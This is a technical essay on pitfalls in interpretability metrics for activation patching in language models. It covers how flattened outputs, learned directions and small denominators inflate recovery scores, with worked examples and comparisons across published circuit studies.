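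### Flattening an output

Suppose that the corrupted run gives John a logit of 5, Mary a logit of 2 and 100 other tokens a logit of 0 each. The clean run has the same logits with the names exchanged. One patch halves every logit in the corrupted run, and another sets them all to zero:

| | Corrupted | All halved | All zero | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of John | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Logit of Mary | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
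| Logit difference | −3 | −1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Normalised recovery | 0% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Log-probability of Mary | −3.54 | −3.74 | −4.62 | −0.54 |
| Probability of Mary | 2.9% | 2.4% | 1.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer mass | 61% | 13% | 2% | 61% |

Halving all the logits makes Mary less likely but scores 25%, the same as a head that adds 1.5 to Mary's logit. Setting them all to zero also makes Mary less likely and leaves the model picking tokens at random, but it scores 50%.

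To see where the 50% comes from, let a patch multiply every logit in the corrupted run by k, a number between 0 and 1. The logit difference shrinks by the same factor, so

R = (1 − k) × (−LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

If the clean and corrupted differences are equal and opposite, the fraction is one half and R = (1 − k) / 2. A flat output, with k = 0, then scores 0.5 however large the original differences were. Swapping the names tends to produce this symmetry. In the TransformerLens tutorial, the average differences are 3.55 and −3.55, so a patch that flattened the output would appear to recover half of the gap.

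A destroyed output's score depends on the clean and corrupted logit differences. It scores 0.83 if the corrupted difference is −5 and the clean one is 1, but only 0.17 if they are −1 and 5. It scores 0 if the two names are equally likely in the corrupted run. Replacing all three names with unrelated ones should therefore remove most of the false positive, since nothing in the corrupted prompt then makes John more likely than Mary. But this replacement changes more than one property of the sentence, so the experiment also identifies different components.

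GPT-2 small's general preference for John, about 1 logit, has little effect on the average score. If John is the wrong answer, the clean and corrupted logit differences might be 2 and −4. A patch that removed everything except the preference would leave a difference of −1, which again scores 0.5. A patch that removed the preference too would score 0.67 on this sentence and 0.33 on the same sentence with the names reversed, which still averages 0.5.

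### Flattening without obvious damage

A patch can flatten the output through the final layer norm. Adding a large vector unrelated to any token increases the number the layer norm divides by, which shrinks all the logits together. If the added vector is as long as the existing residual stream vector and perpendicular to it, the logits fall to about 71% of their former size. Mary's deficit then shrinks from 3 to 2.12, which counts as a 15% recovery even though the patch added no information about either name.

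Some parts of a model do this during normal operation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* describes two kinds of neuron that Stolfo and colleagues found in 2024 in the last MLP. Entropy neurons write in directions that barely affect individual logits but change the layer norm's scale, which makes the output flatter or sharper. Token-frequency neurons push the output towards or away from overall token frequencies. Patching in a more active entropy neuron could improve Mary's logit difference without damaging anything.

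### The mirror image in noising

Noising starts from the clean run, where Mary leads by 3. If the foreign activations halve every logit, her lead drops to 1.5, and if they wipe out the output, it drops to 0. The inserted activation may only have disrupted later layers, but a researcher who measures a 25% or 50% loss of the behaviour may conclude that the model needs the component's information about the names.

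Logprob does not solve this problem. Mary's logprob falls from −0.54 to −2.24 when the logits are halved and to −4.62 when they are set to zero. These drops are 57% and 136% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Mary is the most likely answer in the clean run, so general damage lowers its score on every metric. The component may be necessary in the weak sense that the model works badly with the wrong activation there, but many components are necessary in that sense for any task.

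Patching in both directions doesn't solve the problem if the metric is the logit difference. A flattening patch produces a 50% recovery in denoising and a 50% loss in noising. A component that really carries half the information about who receives the drink produces the same two results.

### How safe is log-probability?

Heimersheim and Nanda compare metrics in a table with a column for false positives from "breaking the model". They mark the logit difference "Yes", a single logit "Maybe", and logprob, probability and binary metrics "No". The "No" for logprob isn't true in general, although it fits the denoising example above, where Mary's logprob falls as the logit difference improves.

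The simplest exception is complete flattening, which gives every token a probability of 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size. This raises the logprob of "Mary" if its probability began below 1/V. In GPT-2 small, 1/V is about 0.002%. Even when Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names, the correct name's average probability was 0.05%, or 25 times 1/V, although individual prompts may fall below that level.

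Partial flattening can raise logprob at much higher starting probabilities. With the logits multiplied by k,

log p(Mary) = k × z_Mary − log Σ exp(k × z_i)

Differentiating with respect to k at k = 1 gives

slope = z_Mary − Σ p(i) × z_i = log p(Mary) + H

where H = −Σ p(i) × log p(i) is the entropy of the corrupted output, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. Flattening means lowering k, so a little of it raises Mary's logprob whenever −log p(Mary) is greater than H.

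The first example already meets this condition, since Mary's negative logprob is 3.54 and the entropy is 2.59. Multiplying all the logits by 0.85 raises Mary's logprob from −3.54 to −3.47, a recovery of 2.5%. Flattening the logits further lowers it again, which is why halving them gave a lower score than the corrupted run.

The effect is much larger when the corrupted run is nearly certain of John. Give John a logit of 20, Mary 12 and 50,000 other tokens 0, and again exchange the names for the clean run:

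| Logits multiplied by | Recovery in logit difference | Log-probability of Mary | Recovery in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | −8.00 | 0% |
| 0.75 | 12.5% | −6.02 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 25% | −5.19 | 35% |
| 0 | 50% | −10.82 | −35% |

Mary starts at 0.03%, well above the uniform level of 0.002%, yet both intermediate patches produce a larger false positive in logprob than in the logit difference. Logprob falls only when the destruction is complete. A rise in logprob therefore rules out flattening only if the corrupted output was uncertain enough to begin with, which a researcher can check by computing its entropy.

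Slightly flattening the output distribution raises a token's logprob if −log of the token's probability is greater than the distribution's entropy. In GPT-2 small with the other name swapped in, the correct name's average probability is 0.03, and −log 0.03 is 3.5. An even spread over 33 tokens has an entropy of 3.5. The actual output's entropy could be higher or lower, so slight flattening could lower or raise the correct name's logprob. With three unrelated names, the value is 7.6, which is the entropy of an even spread over 2,000 tokens. The output is probably less spread out than that, so slight flattening would raise the correct name's logprob.

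Her centred logit is a better guide. In the near-certain example, it falls from 12 to 9, 6 and 0 as the output flattens. Flattening raises a token's centred logit only if the token started below the vocabulary's average logit, which is unlikely for a name where the sentence needs a name.

### Checks on the output

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend confirming an improved logit difference by looking at the logits or logprobs of the individual answers. The next table shows several such checks for three patches of the first corrupted run. Each patch raises Mary's logit relative to John's by 1.5, so each scores 25%. The first halves all the logits, the second lowers only John's, and the third raises Mary's by 0.75 and lowers John's by 0.75. Alice and Bob are two of the 100 tokens with a logit of 0.

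| | All logits halved | John lowered | Mary raised, John lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery in logit difference | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Change in Mary's centred logit | −0.97 | +0.01 | +0.75 |
| Change in Mary's log-probability | −0.20 | +0.60 | +1.07 |
| Answer mass afterwards | 13% | 29% | 46% |
| Recovery against the average of John, Alice and Bob | −4% | 12.5% | 25% |

The centred logits separate all three patches. Mary's logprob shows the flattening but is also positive for the patch that only lowered John, the same ambiguity that arises with inhibition. Answer mass started at 61% and fell in every case, even for the third patch, because moving the two names' logits closer together reduces the sum of their exponentials. A drop in answer mass alone therefore can't identify damage.

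Comparing Mary with the average of several wrong answers helps because flattening mostly lowers the favourite, John, and including the others reduces the effect of his fall on the score. How much this helps depends on where the other answers start. If Alice and Bob had started at 2, level with Mary, halving all the logits would have scored 12.5% instead of −4%. Poonia and Jain use an average of this kind, but also record whether the right letter becomes the highest of the four options. Uniform flattening can't make that happen, because it preserves the order of the logits.

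Using the highest wrong logit, as Dahiya and Blondin do in their three-name margin, does not give this protection. John's logit is the highest in the corrupted run, so halving the logits moves the margin from −3 to −1.5, just as it does the ordinary logit difference.

### A minimum for answer mass

*Test, then Route* uses a probability threshold to guard against destructive patches. In its main task, a model reads a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a new number. The researchers replace the residual stream at the last token in one layer with the stream from another prompt. They count a flipped answer only if "dog" and "cat" still have a combined probability of at least 0.30.

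With this gate, a random vector of matching size flipped the answer about 2% of the time in the English prompts on Gemma-3-4B, and activations from an unrelated item flipped it about 4% of the time. When the activations came from a prompt that differed only in having a number on the other side of the threshold, the flip rate in the best layer was close to 100%.

The paper doesn't give the random vector's flip rate without the gate, so we can't tell how many false flips the gate removed. If a destroyed output left the two answers nearly tied, small random differences could flip the answer up to half the time. But if the random vector rarely flipped the answer even without the gate, the gate removed few false flips.

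The gate also does not apply to the graded recovery score. If the original and donor runs had equal and opposite logit differences, a random vector that erased the model's preference would score about 0.5 on that scale while producing almost no gated flips. In the one null result the paper reports for graded recovery, patching along a random direction recovered 0.03, compared with 0.67 for a learned "truth" direction. However, changing the stream along one direction disturbs the model less than replacing the whole vector, so the 0.03 is weak evidence of what full replacement with a random vector would score.

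Partial damage can also pass the threshold. In the near-certain example, the names still hold 98% of the probability when the logits shrink to three quarters of their original values, and 31% when they halve. Uneven damage can also flip the answer, which uniform flattening can't do. If a patch lowers John's logit from 20 to 11 and Mary's from 12 to 11.5, Mary becomes the higher-scoring name with an answer mass of 76%, and the flip counts even though Mary's logit fell.

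Comparing donor prompts gives better evidence against damage than the gate does. One donor prompt had the two answers in the rule swapped but kept the number above the threshold. At the layer where patching from a donor with a changed number flipped nearly every answer, patching from this one flipped almost none. Swapping the answers changes more of the prompt than changing one digit, so if general disruption had caused the flips, this patch should have caused many too.

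### Chance level among a few answers

Binary metrics have a version of this problem when the researcher makes the model choose from a short list. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) reports a case in which Qwen3.6-27B reads a table that assigns symbols to four languages, then a passage, and has to give the symbol for the passage's language. Mazaheri patches in activations from a prompt with a different table and a passage in another language. If the patch carries the language across, the model should look up the new language in the original prompt's table and choose one particular wrong symbol.

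Without a patch, the model rarely chooses that symbol. If a patch destroys the computation and leaves the model guessing among the four symbols, the model chooses that symbol 25% of the time. Comparing this with the unpatched run gives an effect of about 0.25, even though the patch transferred no information. Mazaheri made this comparison in one run and got "six confident false positives".

The correction uses the other two wrong symbols as a baseline:

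effect = rate of the predicted symbol − average rate of the other two wrong symbols

After correcting the metric so that random guessing scores zero, Mazaheri still found an effect of 0.113 at layer 36 and between 0.227 and 0.400 at layers 39 to 45, depending on how prompts were paired.

The correction assumes that a damaged model guesses evenly, but real models favor some answers over others. Mazaheri calculated that uneven guessing shifted the estimate by +0.004 under one pairing of prompts and −0.015 under another. Under a worst-case assumption about this unevenness, the effects at layers 39 to 45 remained but the one at layer 36 did not.

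The correction also can't distinguish a patch that carries the language from one that overwrites most of the model's late computation. Mazaheri uses accuracy to tell them apart. Accuracy fell from 0.92 without a patch to 0.81 at layer 36 and 0.19 by layer 48, but it appears to be scored against the original answer. If so, the drop is hard to interpret, because a patch that carried the language perfectly would reduce accuracy to zero, and one that overwrote everything might too.

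### Patches that should have no specific effect

A null patch disturbs the model in a similar way to the real patch but lacks the information under study. If flattening explains the result, the null patch should score about as well as the real one. This test works with any metric, including graded recovery, and the researcher doesn't need to know how the damage happens.

The most common null is a random vector with the same length as the change made by the real patch. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) uses one when measuring normalised recovery in logit difference, along with a random subspace that excludes the learned directions. Matching the length helps because the final layer norm responds to length. But a random vector mostly lies in directions that have little effect on later layers, so it may disturb them less than real activations that conflict with the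 rest of the prompt.

*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) shows how a patch's size can inflate its rescue score. It studies models that send each token to a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. In Qwen3, patching one chosen expert gave a rescue score of 0.513, against 0.054 for a comparison expert. After the researchers scaled the two patches to the same length, the scores were 0.239 and 0.051. Matching the lengths removed more than half of the chosen expert's score but left it well ahead of the comparison expert. In another model, Mixtral, the comparison expert scored higher than the candidate at equal length, 0.108 to 0.046, so the test gave no reason to single out the candidate.

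Activations from an unrelated prompt are a stricter null because later layers can process them. As a control, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) computes its edit on a different prompt of similar length, rescales it and applies it to the original prompt. It treats random vectors as a secondary check, "never a substitute for the structured nulls". *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) runs one control with activations from a prompt that has the same rule but different tokens, and another that patches the same number of heads outside the circuit. It attributes the effect to the circuit only if the real patch outperforms both controls.

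*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* moves activations from questions the model answered with low confidence into high-confidence ones, and the reverse. The first swap lowers the stated confidence and the second raises it. General damage could do the same if it pulled every answer towards the middle of the scale. To check for this, the paper also swaps activations between questions with the same level of confidence. Damage should have a similar effect in these swaps, but the changes were larger when the confidence levels differed.

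Null patches that carry some of the relevant information can cause the opposite error, hiding part of a real result when their effect is subtracted. For example, an unrelated sentence about John and Mary may still favour one of them. A single random vector may be unusually harmless or harmful. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) compares each real patch with 32 random ones of the same length and one that carries the wrong operation. It also includes four patches that should change nothing, such as replacing an activation with itself, to catch errors in the code.

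### Do ordinary patches flatten outputs?

This problem may matter mainly for crude interventions. Heimersheim and Nanda say that activations from real prompts tend to keep a model closer to its normal operation than ablations do. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping names rather than adding noise for the same reason. They offer some evidence from the name mover heads, which gave the indirect object an average of 58% of their attention in clean runs. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with the roles reversed, whereas adding noise left 26% of attention on one name and 21% on the other.

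Patching results also depended on the type of corruption. When Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads after a name swap, the logit difference recovered fully and the name movers' attention was nearly normal. After noise was added instead, the same patch recovered only 49% of the logit difference and did not repair the attention. This supports the reply for one well-studied circuit, although attention patterns don't directly show whether the output became flatter.

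Activations taken from real prompts can still form an unnatural combination when patched in together. Mazaheri found an effect of only 0.025 from patching 14 attention and MLP outputs at once, compared with 0.425 from replacing the residual stream in one layer, possibly because the separate outputs no longer fitted together. In *Test, then Route*, patching every head in the late layers of Gemma-3-12B recovered 9% of the logit difference, while patching ten selected heads recovered 58%. Both results suggest such a mismatch, but neither shows that the model's outputs flattened.

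Checking that the patched activations look normal is not enough either. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* compares the direction and length of its patched activations with the natural variation between prompts and concludes that its interventions stayed within the normal range. That holds for the patching figures it reports, but its stronger steering vectors produced cosine similarities of 0.992 to 0.995, below a natural range that starts at about 0.998. More importantly, an activation can look normal where the researcher inserts it and still conflict with what later layers read from other positions.

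A direct test would measure the flattening in the output. Leaving out Mary and John, the researcher could fit the centred logits of all the other tokens in the patched run to those in the corrupted run:

z_patched(i) ≈ k × z_corrupted(i)

k should stay near 1 if a patch only changes the choice between the names or adds changes unrelated to the existing logits. A flattening patch should push k below 1, and the formula for R then estimates how much of the score comes from flattening. When the two logit differences are equal and opposite, flattening accounts for 5 percentage points of recovery at k = 0.9 and 25 points at k = 0.5.

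Entropy would be less reliable, because it can also rise when a sound patch brings two names closer to a tie. To test the reply, researchers would need to compute k for patches to single heads, MLPs and the residual stream on several tasks, and compare the values with those for null patches. If patches from matched prompts almost always have a k near 1 while random vectors do not, the false positive is rare in ordinary work.

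## What a recovery above 100 percent shows

Uniform flattening can inflate the logit difference, but it cannot push normalised recovery above 100%, because erasing John's lead only brings Mary level with him. Many published scores exceed 100%, and researchers disagree about what the excess means. Some treat a larger recovery as stronger evidence, reasoning that if patching one part of a model restores more of the behaviour than patching another, the first part is probably more involved in it. Others argue that 100% means matching the clean run, so 130% is as far from a match as 70%.

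A patch can recover more than 100% of the logit difference without raising Mary's logit. Suppose the corrupted run gives John a logit of 5, Mary 2, "the" 1 and "them" 0, and the clean run swaps the two names' logits. A patch that only lowers John's logit to −3 raises the logit difference (Mary minus John) from −3 to 5, a recovery of 133%. Mary's probability is then 66%, compared with 93% in the clean run, and the recovery in logprob is 89%.

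The log-probability recovery can barely exceed 100% here, because even a probability of 1 for Mary would score only 102%. Recovery above 100% is therefore mostly a problem for the logit difference.

### Circuits that outperform the model

Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by running the clean prompt and replacing the signals outside the circuit with ones that lack the relevant information. Faithfulness is how well the circuit still reproduces the full model's behaviour. A circuit can outperform the full model if the replaced parts were suppressing the correct answer.

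Suppose the name movers add 4 to Mary's lead, other helpful heads add 3, and negative heads subtract 3. Without any of them, her lead is 0.

| Heads kept | Mary's lead | Share of the full model's lead |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 100% |
| All except the negative heads | 7 | 175% |
| All except the other helpful heads | 1 | 25% |
| Name movers only | 4 | 100% |

The last circuit scores 100% even though it leaves out two groups of heads that each shift the lead by 3 logits, because the two shifts happen to cancel. On a prompt where the negative heads subtracted only 1 logit, the full model's lead would be 6 and the same circuit would score 67%.

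Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the absolute gap between the average logit difference of their circuit and that of GPT-2 small. The gap was 0.46, and the full model's logit difference was 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of it. This measure scores an excess of 0.46 the same as a shortfall of 0.46. Their circuit also includes both negative name movers, so they did not reach 87% by leaving out heads they knew lowered the logit difference.

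Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the 87% depends heavily on how the test was run. Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages. Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead, which they consider closer to the original hypothesis because that hypothesis describes a set of connections. The median score rose to well over 100%, so the connections outside the circuit were, on balance, lowering Mary's lead.

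Other choices also changed the score. It fell when Miller and colleagues made the replacements at every token position instead of only the positions the circuit leaves out. When they replaced whole heads, it also fell if they used activations from one unrelated sentence instead of an average, or if they averaged over fewer sentences. They suggest that such scores might have led Wang and colleagues to include different connections in their circuit.

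There may be no single correct replacement, because the choice partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, in which one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every input of a given length, so replacing this signal with the one from another input of that length changes nothing, and the circuit can leave the connection out. If the signal is replaced with zeros instead, the positions are lost, so the circuit has to include the connection.

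### Two aims, two scores

The benchmark *MIB* argues that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two goals. One is to find the components that help a model do a task. The other is to find every component that strongly affects performance on the task, including those that make it worse. Negative heads should be left out only for the first goal.

Both of the benchmark's scores start from the same ratio. With m for the logit difference,

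f = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

where the empty circuit is the model with every component replaced. *MIB* computes f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and plots it against size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so 0 is best and an excess counts against a method as much as a shortfall.

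The benchmark also builds different circuits for the two scores. For CPR it keeps the edges with the highest estimated effects, and for CMD those with the largest effects in either direction. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, this gives very different results:

| How the method chooses edges | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| By patching each edge | 2.30 | 0.02 |
| By learning which edges preserve the model's output | 0.97 | 0.03 |

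Circuits that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1. Patching each edge gave a CPR of 2.30, so the circuits built from helpful edges recovered 230% on average over the sizes. Some must have recovered more than that, because a circuit containing every edge always recovers exactly 100%. When circuits found with the same patching method kept the strong negative edges, their average distance from the model fell to 2 percentage points.

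A CPR of 2.30 is therefore a good result if the goal is to find the components that favour Mary, but the circuits behind that score are poor explanations of how GPT-2 small arrives at its actual lead of about 3.5 logits. Conmy and colleagues objected to searches that maximise the logit difference for the same reason.

CMD doesn't rule out omissions whose effects cancel. In the example above, the circuit with only name movers has f = 1, so it would count as a perfect match at that size. Such a coincidence is unlikely to keep recurring, so a good score at one size is weaker evidence than good scores across many sizes.

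### When the higher score goes to the worse circuit

Scores below 100% have a related problem, because the circuit with the higher score may not be the better one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often this happens. They took pairs of circuits with the same number of components and compared two quantities for each:

- F, the faithfulness score on one set of 100 prompts, such as the negative KL divergence from the full model.
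- Q, the share of answers on 100 other prompts that match the full model's answers. For the later-year task, Q is instead the share of answers that are valid later years.

A score misranks a pair of circuits if one has the higher Q but the other has the higher F. The circuits came from four search methods: ACDC, edge attribution patching, EAP-IG and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over the edges. Each method ran 30 times with different prompts on four tasks: indirect objects, later years, Python documentation and acronyms.

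| Search method | Pairs misranked by KL divergence | Pairs misranked by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 19.8% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 23.5% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 17.1% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 8.4% |
| All four | 18.0% | 16.4% |

The logit-difference rates for the separate methods come from adding up the per-task counts in the paper's appendix. Neither metric is clearly better on these tasks. But on ten small models built to contain known mechanisms, the logit difference misranked 21.7% of pairs, compared with 8.7% for KL divergence. Geng and colleagues treat a larger logit difference as better without limit, so a circuit's score keeps rising even after its logit difference exceeds the model's. That may explain some of these misrankings.

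Most of the errors on the four language-model tasks were small. When KL divergence chose the worse circuit, the median loss in Q was 0.67 percentage points. Each of the 100 prompts was tested with three sets of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt that is two answers out of 300. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed by 5 points or more. Replacing the outside signals with zeros made the errors more common, at 41.2% of pairs, and larger, with an average loss of 5.6 points.

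Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replacements, which change the signals that a circuit's components normally receive from outside it. Two circuits can react differently to that change. To test this explanation, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits. For 96 of the pairs, they found a set of signals that, when restored, made KL divergence rank the circuit with the higher Q above the other, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so it would help to know how often the same procedure overturns a correct ranking.

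To compute Q, Geng and colleagues replace everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, the same intervention they used to obtain the 13.2% to 24.4% range for KL divergence. If the replacements distort a circuit's computation, they distort Q as well. The misranking rates therefore measure how often a graded score and a count of matching answers disagree about circuits tested with the same kind of replacement. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the rates don't establish which circuit is closer to the model's real mechanism.

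### How a part can exceed the whole

Over-recovery is harder to explain when a researcher patches only part of one activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction in a model's activations so that patching along it makes the corrupted run give the clean run's answer. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods by the size of their effects, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. The CausalGym paper concluded that DAS "consistently finds the most causally-efficacious features". But patching the whole activation also transfers any information that this direction carries.

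Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain the excess with the same kind of first-order estimate that attribution patching uses. Let Δ be the clean activation minus the corrupted one, and let w be the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that activation. Then

effect of patching the whole ≈ w · Δ

effect of patching along a unit direction d ≈ (w · d) × (d · Δ)

A dot product splits into a sum over perpendicular directions, so adding the second expression over a full set of them gives w · Δ. The effects of the parts therefore sum to the effect of the whole. One part's effect exceeds the effect of the whole exactly when the other parts have a negative total effect.

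Their two-dimensional example shows where the pull can come from. The input changes only the first coordinate, so Δ = (1, 0), but the output depends on both, so w = (1, 1). Let d point halfway between these two vectors:

| Patch | Change in the activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Along d | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The rest | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The second coordinate is the same in both runs, but patching along the learned direction d moves it by 0.354, and the output happens to respond to that change. The rest of the difference between the runs has a negative effect because it moves the coordinate back, not because any component is suppressing the answer.

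If every pair of prompts shares one output direction at an angle θ to the average change in the activation, the largest possible recovery is

½ × (1 + 1 / cos θ)

This is 1.207 at 45° and grows quickly as the angle approaches 90°. On tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the last layer, where the formula gives 3.3. Most of the change between the two activations there has little to do with the output, so a direction that exploits the difference can have a large effect.

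### What the training objective does

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the prediction at the final token after the last layer. That one activation determines the model's next-token prediction, so patching all of it recovers exactly 100%. They trained DAS in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, using cross-entropy, the negative logprob of the desired answer, as the loss. The search can go past the clean run's logit difference because cross-entropy keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more likely.

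With this loss, DAS exceeded 100% in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The learned direction recovered 298% in one example, where Qwen2.5-0.5B reads a movie review and has to conclude that the movie is "great" or "terrible".

They then changed only the objective, to a squared-error loss, which penalises the patch for overshooting the clean logit difference as well as for falling short of it. From the same starting directions, DAS now ended up a median of 3.0% away from full recovery. It would be odd for the 298% figure to depend so much on the choice of objective if it measured how strongly the model itself uses the direction.

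Inside the network, patching a whole activation usually recovers less than 100%, because other positions still carry the old information. For the verb in the movie review at layer 10, patching the whole activation recovered 9%, while patching only the direction learned by DAS recovered 86%. One part of the activation therefore had more than nine times the effect of the whole, though neither figure looks suspicious alone because both are below 100%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held later attention patterns at their unpatched values, the DAS score fell to 9%, the same as the score for the whole activation. The learned direction had worked mostly by making later heads attend more to the verb.

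A loss that targeted 100% recovery didn't solve the problem at such sites, because patching the whole activation there does not recover 100%. A loss that targeted the effect of patching the whole activation brought the scores close to that effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also re-examined a well-known score of 109.8%, which Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 for patching a single sentiment direction at every position of a layer in Pythia-1.4B. Patching the whole layer would score exactly 100%, since later layers take no other input. Running the same code again gave 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the original excess may be only noise. In Pythia-410M the direction scored 198.8%, and the interval included 100% only after a correction for the small number of training runs.

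Accuracy can miss an excess that shows up in the logit difference. In 317 of the last-layer cases where DAS exceeded 100%, both the learned direction and the whole activation produced the desired answer on every test pair. Switching to accuracy would make the two look equal without changing what the patch does to the model.

Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that a larger effect from a learned direction is not, by itself, stronger evidence. They recommend reporting it alongside the effect of the whole activation at the same site, which takes only a few extra runs per prompt. If the learned direction has a clear effect but the whole activation does not, the result shows that the site can influence the answer but gives no evidence that the model normally uses it for this purpose.

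### Small denominators

A recovery can also exceed 100% because its denominator, the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, is very small. If a patch adds 0.5 logits to Mary's lead, the recovery is 12.5% when the gap is 4 logits and 500% when it is 0.1. If Mary's lead is slightly larger in the corrupted run than in the clean run, so that the gap is −0.1, the same patch gives a recovery of −500%.

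One such prompt can dominate an average. Suppose that nine prompts have a gap of 4 and the patch adds 2 to each, while a tenth has a gap of 0.02 and the patch adds 0.4:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the ten recoveries | (9 × 50% + 2,000%) / 10 = 245% |
| Average improvement divided by average gap | 1.84 / 3.602 = 51% |

The second calculation is much more stable. Miller and colleagues found that the order of averaging and dividing also matters for the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had divided one average by another. Averaging the percentages for individual prompts instead gave substantially higher scores, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

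However, dividing the averages hides how much scores vary between prompts. A circuit that scores 150% on half the prompts and 50% on the rest can average 100% without matching the model on any of them. Miller and colleagues found wide variation between prompts and recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average.

Filters can remove the smallest gaps before they are used as divisors. Tanyel and Ayvaz keep a combination of model and task only if it has at least 20 independent test items and the 95% interval for the average gap lies above zero. They also divide average effects by average gaps. In its tests of learned features, *MIB* keeps only examples where the model answers both the original prompt and the altered ones correctly. This rule guarantees a positive gap in logit difference when the two correct answers differ. The rule that Punzo and colleagues use to select their prompts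 about people and things also guarantees a positive gap. These gaps can still be small, so requiring a minimum size would be safer when computing a ratio.

Discarding the prompts on which the model barely distinguishes the answers limits the conclusion to the prompts that remain. Reporting the improvement in logits as well requires no division and lets readers see whether a recovery of 500% means 20 logits or 0.5 logits.

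### Testing for a real suppressor

A recovery above 100% can also be genuine. Wang and colleagues replaced what heads 10.7 and 11.10 send directly to the output with their activations from a sentence about three unrelated people, and Mary's lead rose well above its normal level. The rise did not come from a direction trained to produce a large effect or from a small denominator. These heads reduce Mary's lead, so a patch or circuit that disables them should give a recovery above 100%.

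Take the circuit that scored 175% because it lacked the negative heads. If their absence explains the excess, three further experiments should agree:

1. Adding the negative heads back to the circuit should bring the score down to about 100%, whereas adding the same number of randomly chosen heads should not.
2. Removing the negative heads from the otherwise intact model should raise Mary's lead from 4 to about 7.
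3. In both cases the change should come mainly from Mary's centred logit, because these heads write against her name. If John's logit moves instead, something else is responsible.

The numbers will not match exactly in a real model, because negative and backup heads respond to changes in other heads. But if removing the supposed suppressor from the intact model has no effect, it cannot be what normally suppresses the answer.

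For a learned direction, the equivalent explanation is that the whole activation carries a second feature that works against the answer, and the direction leaves that feature out. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested one version of this explanation on sentences where a verb must agree with a singular or plural subject. CausalGym's prompts change both the subject's number and the noun itself, for example from "minister" to "senators". If the change of noun were working against the answer, prompts that change only the number should remove the excess over 100 percent.

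The excess stayed almost the same. Median recovery per model ranged from 120% to 214% with the new prompts and from 117% to 209% with the old ones, and DAS exceeded 100% in all 84 combinations of model and task. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. The test can't separate number from some other property of plural words, but it rules out the most obvious suppressor.

Even without a suppressor, the patched output has moved further, and researchers disagree about what that means. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that a learned direction can create an illusion by activating a pathway that the model leaves dormant. Another group replied that such effects may reveal latent causal structure in the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest looking for ordinary inputs that open the same pathways. Finding some would show that the model can use these pathways without intervention; otherwise,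 they may exist only under patching.
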